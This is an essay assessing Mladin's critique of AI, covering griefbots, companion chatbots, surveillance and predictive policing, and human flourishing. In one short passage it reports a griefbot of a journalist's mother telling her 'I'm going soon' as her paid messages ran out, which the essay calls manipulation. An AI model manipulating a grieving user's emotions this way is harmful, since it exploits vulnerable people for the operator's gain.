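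Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos (2026), in *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning*, use evidence that is closer to the experience of real mourners. *AI & Society* published the article as a review, but it draws on ten press reports about users and fifteen interviews with people who imagined using a "thanabot" (another word for a griefbot) in 2040. They use these cases to illustrate a theory, not to estimate how common any reaction is. They conclude that griefbots are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that much depends on their design, the mourner's family and friends, and the business behind them.

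One of the article's cases strongly supports Mladin. The journalist Liz Jones said she felt more grief after talking to a bot of her mother. As Jones's paid messages ran out, the bot began saying "I'm going soon," which is a clear example of manipulation. But the same article describes a Chinese programmer, Yu Jialin, who made a bot of his grandfather. His grandmother, whose family had avoided mentioning her husband, thanked Yu for letting her see him and talk to him again.

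Li and Lan offer the best evidence about users. Most of the people they studied said the bots gave them emotional relief, though many were also wary of becoming dependent. But Li and Lan found these people on social media platforms where users discuss digital mourning, and anyone who gave up in distress after a week could not take part. They had no comparison group, and they say the long-term effects are unclear. On this evidence, griefbots sometimes comfort people and sometimes hurt them. Nobody has yet shown that griefbots generally prolong grief, though Mladin states as fact that those without safeguards do. No study of mourners could settle his claim that a simulation cannot love.

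### Can a relationship help if only one side can love?

An obvious objection to Mladin is that a griefbot can do some good without loving anyone. One of Li and Lan's interviewees felt guilty for having thought that death might be better for her suffering grandmother. She talked to the bot and felt forgiven, though she said she knew it was not real. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that therapists might use griefbots in the empty chair exercise, in which a mourner speaks to an absent person as if they were there. The exercise can help even though the chair cannot love the mourner. Hatherley and colleagues call for research before griefbots are used this way.

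Mladin can accept most of this, since he already allows that limited use may help. He could add that an empty chair, unlike a bot, does not answer. A woman who imagines her grandmother's forgiveness draws on what she knows of her grandmother, but a bot may offer forgiveness because its makers trained it to be agreeable. The relief is real and may be worth having, but it is not a reconciliation, because only her grandmother could forgive her.

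The objection exposes a gap in his definition of love. A newborn makes no sacrifices for its parents, yet they plainly have a relationship with it. They can have one because the baby is somebody, who receives their love before it can return it. If Mladin is right about simulations, nobody receives what a mourner says to a griefbot. Whether a relationship is possible therefore depends more on whether anyone is there than on whether they can love back.

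### Schneider's case for treating chatbots as persons

Nathan Schneider, a professor of media studies at the University of Colorado Boulder, thinks people can decide how to treat a chatbot without settling what it is. He argued in the Catholic magazine *America* in early 2026 that treating a chatbot as a person may be the healthiest way to look after the technology.

Schneider starts with the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe the character it wants Claude to have. He reads it as evidence that developers govern a model better by appealing to its identity and values than by giving it bare instructions. He points out that people already treat companies as persons, and that Indigenous communities who regard rivers and mountains as kin have been especially good at caring for them. He also suggests that personhood may be best understood as who people become, and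 whom they get to know, through relationships. He thinks that calling a chatbot a person exposes a contradiction in leaving it to profit-seeking companies, because a person expects to be more than a product.

Schneider's view of personhood sounds much like Mladin's, so he is harder to argue against than someone who thinks relationships are unimportant. But his best evidence is about how to train and govern a model, and it does not show that treating one as a person is good for a lonely or grieving user. His comparisons with Pepsi and a river don't show this either, because people who say that Pepsi wants something don't expect it to comfort them, and a river doesn't tell them it misses them.

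Schneider's advice also works badly for griefbots. If the bot is a person, it is someone other than the dead grandmother, whom a company has made to impersonate her. That would give Mladin another reason to object. Schneider's argument works better for a chatbot that doesn't impersonate anyone, because users can be courteous to it without believing anything false. Mladin would still want them to remember what it is.

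### Chatbots that imitate nobody

Companion chatbots are far more common than griefbots, though Mladin says much less about them. Replika began as a griefbot that its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, made after a friend died, and later became a general companion. Mladin's report lists over two million Replika users, but the company now claims more than 40 million, according to Otago Daily Times' *Cuddling up to the computer*. The article also reports that a third of UK citizens sampled by the UK's AI Security Institute had used AI for emotional support and social interaction. Far fewer people form attachments. According to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), under 10% of people aged 25 to 34 said they felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate.

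Only part of Mladin's case against griefbots applies to AI companions. A companion that doesn't imitate a real person can't lead users to confuse a dead person with the means of remembering her, and it raises no question about a dead person's consent. His argument from love applies in full, because a companion has no body either. So does his point about seeing persons everywhere, though loneliness may take the place of grief. The most likely deception is also different, because users may know that they are talking to software and still believe that it cares about them.

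Scientific American describes a man called Mike who created a companion named Anne with an app called Soulmate. When the app closed in 2023, he said he felt he was losing the love of his life. Anne could not show up for Mike once the company had shut her down, much as Mladin would predict. But people lose human partners too, and Mike's pain at losing Anne does not show that he would have been better off without her.

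Jason Thatcher, a researcher quoted in Axios' *finding love in a bot* (2026), says it is still an open question whether such attachments are healthy, but that the bots can provide emotional relief and may help with loneliness. Mladin's premises suggest asking how a companion affects a person's other relationships. Axios lists practice for human company among the main reasons people use these bots. A man who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot before having it with his brother is using the machine for the sake of a relationship that Mladin values. If he talks to the chatbot so that he never has to ring his brother, Mladin has good reason to worry, even if the man feels less lonely.

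## Human judgement, human limits and what AI is for

People can decide not to use a griefbot or a companion app, but they have far less choice about the data collection that Mladin describes in *Data and Dignity*. He calls it the surveillance system, a name he prefers to Zuboff's "surveillance capitalism" because he thinks it is more than an economic system, and police forces and public agencies also take part in it.

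### From tracking to decisions

Mladin, writing in early 2023, divides the system into six steps.

1. **Tracking.** Companies follow people across phones, apps and websites, and increasingly through objects such as televisions and doorbells. Meta uses a piece of code called Meta Pixel to record what people look at and buy elsewhere on the web.
2. **Pooling.** Companies combine each person's data with data from billions of others.
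3. **Analysis.** Machine learning models find patterns in the pooled data.
4. **Prediction.** From these patterns, companies infer things about a person that he or she never disclosed.
5. **Sale.** Companies sell the profiles and predictions, though not usually the raw data, to advertisers, banks, insurers and employers, often through firms called data brokers. Mladin reports that one broker, Acxiom, had 10,000 attributes on 2.5 billion consumers in 2018.
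6. **Use.** The buyers target people with advertisements, or decide whether to lend to them, hire them or investigate them.

Pooling data makes it hard for anyone to opt out. A company draws its conclusions about one person mostly from other people's data, so it may need only a few clues about that person. Mladin cites research in which 68 Facebook Likes, on any subject, were enough to predict someone's sexual orientation or mental health conditions.

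Mladin thinks this system, which he calls "decidedly non-relational", wrongs people partly because of how it gathers knowledge about them. A friend learns about someone by spending time with her, and she can tell him when he gets her wrong, which she can't do with a data broker she has never heard of. A legal right to see and correct her profile would meet part of this complaint, but she would still have no relationship with the broker.

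The other wrong is to her agency, her ability to act intentionally. Mladin draws here on Tristan Harris, a design ethicist, who says that pulling down to refresh a screen works like playing a slot machine, because the reward comes only sometimes. An endless feed also removes the points where people would naturally stop. But Mladin does not think users are helpless. He rejects talk of people "trading" their data, which makes them sound too rational, and is also wary of Zuboff's word "extraction", which leaves them no part in what happens. He suggests instead that people acquiesce casually and that companies also manipulate them into taking part. This is probably closer than either word to what happens when someone clicks "accept all" to read a recipe.

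### A list of 400 young people

One of Mladin's examples of the last step is predictive policing, in which software forecasts crimes and sometimes who will commit them. Mladin describes how the authorities in Amsterdam listed 400 young people, ranked by an algorithm's estimate of how likely they were to offend. Many came from deprived neighbourhoods and had committed no offence.

Mladin discusses this case before he introduces his account of human beings as relational, agential and embodied, and he does not return to the case to apply the account. The relational part fits well, because officials who may never have met a boy form a view of him from data about other people, and he has had no chance to earn their trust or answer them. The list also threatens his agency, because the judgement never depended on his behaviour and he can behave well for years without escaping it. Mladin objects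 that predictive policing recycles the past as "self-fulfilling predictions". If officers watch the boy more closely because he is on the list, they will find more of what he does wrong, and the list will seem to have been right.

The embodied part of Mladin's account adds little here, except that the police can stop and search an actual boy, not just his profile. It is more useful against facial recognition, because people can't change their faces the way they change a password, and cameras can capture faces from a distance without anyone noticing. Mladin also cites the Jewish philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought responsibility for another person can begin with meeting that person's face. Software that matches a face against a police database uses it only to identify the person.

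People can commit all of these wrongs without a computer. A sergeant who suspects a boy because his older brother is a thief also judges him by someone else's record. Software lets police forces do this to hundreds of people at once, and makes it look like a calculation rather than a prejudice.

### Privacy as love of neighbour

The boy in Amsterdam also shows why Mladin thinks privacy involves more than controlling one's own data. Even perfect control over his own phone would not have kept him off a list that the authorities built from other people's records. Mladin says a Christian defence of privacy begins with care for others, especially the most vulnerable, and not with the individual's right to self-determination. Each person's data helps train systems that affect everyone else. For example, a careful driver who lets an insurer track his car shares only his own data and might get a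 discount, but he also helps the insurer identify night-shift workers as bad risks and charge them more.

This is Mladin's most original idea about data, and it explains why someone with nothing to hide should still care about privacy. But it is hard to act on. Mladin admits that data circulates so opaquely that these effects are difficult to trace, so the driver cannot know whether he is harming anybody. Love of neighbour can also be a reason to share data, as when a patient gives her medical records to a cancer study. Mladin's principle allows for this, but the individual choices he recommends all involve disclosing less, such as rejecting default settings, using search engines and email services that protect privacy, and even feeding trackers misleading data.

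Mladin's account of privacy still depends partly on control. When he complains that people cannot correct what companies infer about them, he is complaining about a lack of control. In *Defending Privacy*, he readily grants that the usual view has much in its favour when people have lost so much control to corporations. Love of neighbour gives people a reason to want control and guides how they should use it, but it does not replace it.

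### Would an accurate and fair system be acceptable?

Much of Mladin's evidence concerns machines' mistakes. He cites hospital software in the United States that gave White patients priority over sicker Black patients, and he warns that faulty face matches can lead police to arrest innocent people. Engineers can reduce such faults, and a criticism of AI based only on them would then lose its force.

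People also judge badly. Mladin himself cites a 2015 study in which a model that used only Facebook Likes rated people's personalities more accurately than those close to them did. If software can judge a man better than his friends can, it may well judge him better than a bank manager who has met him once, and requiring a human decision could then lead to a worse one.

Mladin cites the study as a warning, though, and he is right to do so when it comes to manipulation. A company that knows exactly when a teenager feels lonely can exploit her loneliness more effectively than one that guesses. Greater accuracy makes this wrong worse, and treating every group equally would not correct it, because the company would still be exploiting people's weaknesses.

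His objection to predictive policing also holds. Even if nine out of ten people on a list would go on to offend, and this were true for every ethnic group, police who treated all of them as criminals would be punishing people for things they had not done, and that one in ten would never do. Mladin asks whether people will let others treat them as "stimulus-response automatons" or as creatures free to defy predictions. He also cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz on the danger of treating a prediction about someone as a certainty. But this objection is to how the police use the list. A city that kept the list confidential and used it only to offer apprenticeships would not be denying anyone's freedom.

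Decisions about who gets help are a harder case for Mladin's account. An accurate replacement for the hospital software would direct care to the sick patients whom the old version passed over. He wants to protect vulnerable neighbours like these, and a tired doctor working without the new software might serve them worse, so his own principle seems to favour using it.

Mladin could still ask that patients be able to challenge the software's result and that a particular doctor answer for it. He does not propose this explicitly, but it follows from his complaint about correction and from his view that acting well includes giving a truthful account of what one has done. It would also guard against what he calls the "AI Halo Effect", a naive belief in the objectivity of data and machines. This risk grows as the software improves, because a doctor who has seen it be right many times may stop checking.

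Mladin's case depends only partly on error and bias. Without them it is narrower, but it still rules out manipulating people and punishing them in advance. It does not rule out algorithmic decisions as such, and he would have to accept some that are better than the human decisions they replace.

### What it means to flourish

Many people join the surveillance system willingly. Mladin observes in *Data and Dignity* that they hand over data about their bodies and moods because they want to control both. He returns to these "quantified selves" in his Seen & Unseen essay, where he predicts that companies will find it easy to sell them enhancements as the way to flourish.

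When a *Financial Times* journalist asked Hinton about a future in which people become cyborgs, with artificial parts and chemical enhancements to prolong their lives, he answered, "What's wrong with that?" Mladin replies that this future rests on a mistake about flourishing. For Aristotle, people flourish when they fulfil their nature by practising the virtues. For the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, they flourish when they live in line with their proper end, which is communion with God. Mladin contrasts both views with the "maximal human flourishing" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says he wants to enable. Mladin takes this to mean endless growth in an individual's capacities, choices and lifespan.

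The contrast is useful, but Mladin's only evidence for his reading of Altman is the phrase itself, which could equally describe a world where nobody dies of malaria. Aristotle also supports the contrast less than Mladin suggests. He thought that flourishing required some health, money and good luck as well as virtue, so he would not have despised a technology that supplied them. He would have questioned the word "maximal", though, because he thought virtues such as courage lay between extremes. Courage lies between cowardice and recklessness, so a man does not become braver simply by becoming more willing to take risks.

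Mladin argues that limits are gifts because dependence and vulnerability are the conditions in which people practise faith, hope and love together. This has some merit, since people who never needed anything from anyone would have little occasion to trust, and nobody could look after them. But dependence alone doesn't make a limit a gift. An illness such as cancer also makes people dependent, and often brings families closer, without being a gift.

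### Healing and enhancement

Mladin does not accept that conclusion. In the same Seen & Unseen essay, he calls disease, cruelty and injustice "distortions and privations" that people rightly try to repair, and he calls modern medicine a huge blessing. He therefore needs to separate the limits people should honour from the privations doctors should treat. He predicts that the line between therapy and enhancement will become increasingly blurred, but he does not say where it is now.

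The line between healing and enhancement is already blurred. A vaccine gives a healthy child protection she did not have. An artificial hip is the kind of part Hinton was asked about, and few people would call its owner a cyborg. A drug that slowed ageing would be harder still to classify, because it would prevent diseases by changing something that happens to everybody. If ageing is a privation, the drug is medicine, but if ageing is a creaturely limit, taking it means refusing a gift. Even death is hard to count as a gift, because St Paul calls it the last enemy (1 Corinthians 15:26).

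Mladin comes closest to a criterion when he says that being human does not mean upgrading oneself "without end to avoid vulnerability and death". He is condemning an aim more than a treatment. His remark might apply to a billionaire who takes a life-extending drug because he has devoted his life to not dying, but not to a grandmother who takes the same drug to look after her grandchildren for longer. Christians could use it to examine their own motives, but a regulator could not use it to decide whether to license the drug.

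His earlier three-part account works better, although he does not use it for this purpose. In *Data and Dignity*, Mladin lists brain-computer interfaces among the technologies that do not bode well for human agency. But an implant that let a paralysed woman speak to her family would strengthen both her agency and her relationships. If its maker sold recordings of her brain activity to advertisers, the same implant would violate both. Mladin allows that such devices may contribute to flourishing, and he worries mainly about what the surveillance system would do with them. On this account, the implant's effect on the woman matters more than whether it counts as healing or enhancement. Some cases remain hard, such as a drug that makes a healthy student cleverer without harming her friendships or her freedom.

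### What Mladin wants from AI

Mladin is more specific about regulation than about products. He wants researchers and regulators to have access to companies' data and algorithms, including proprietary ones. He also thinks governments should seriously consider banning all commercial activity that involves personal data. This is drastic, and the report he cites in support concerns a much narrower ban on surveillance-based advertising. He also discusses a ban on facial recognition at length, but he reports other people's calls for it without clearly adding his own.

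His best design proposal comes from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked its internal research, and the Center for Humane Technology. They suggest removing the share button from a post once users have passed it on twice, so that sharing it further takes deliberate effort. The proposal suits Mladin's idea of agency well, because it slows people down without a company or an algorithm deciding which opinions they may read.

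Mladin says much less about what a good AI company would do. In *Defending Privacy*, he calls for business models centred on human flourishing and dignity, but he does not explain how they would make money. A company could charge its users instead of selling advertisements, but people who could not pay might then be left with the services that track them, which ought to worry someone who regards privacy as love of neighbour.

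The 2025 essay is vaguer still. Mladin wants people to receive technology as a gift without believing its "counterfeit promise of salvation", and medicine is his only example of such a gift. He doesn't say whether a teacher should use AI to plan lessons or a vicar to draft a sermon. Some of this restraint is deliberate. In *Data and Dignity* he rejects the belief that every social ill has a technical solution, and he ends by recommending that people make friends across political and religious divides and join communities that meet in person. Even so, he says more about what AI cannot replace than about what it is for.

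Pope Leo XIV considers the same question in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the rights of workers (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). At its launch, Anna Rowlands said that the Pope asks in it what it means to be a flourishing human being in a time of AI (*Address by Anna Rowlands*, 2026). She added that neither the encyclical nor today's technologies are neutral, and Mladin starts from the same point.

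Mladin and the encyclical differ in how much emphasis they put on power. Mladin calls power a valid and important way to analyse the data economy but thinks protecting dignity matters more. As Rowlands describes it, the encyclical warns of a growing culture of power that is changing work, family, education and politics, and calls for people to share power instead of dominating one another. That call fills a gap in Mladin's proposals. He mentions that companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to assign work. Opening those algorithms to researchers and regulators would let experts check whether they treat drivers fairly, but it would not give drivers any say in how the algorithms work.
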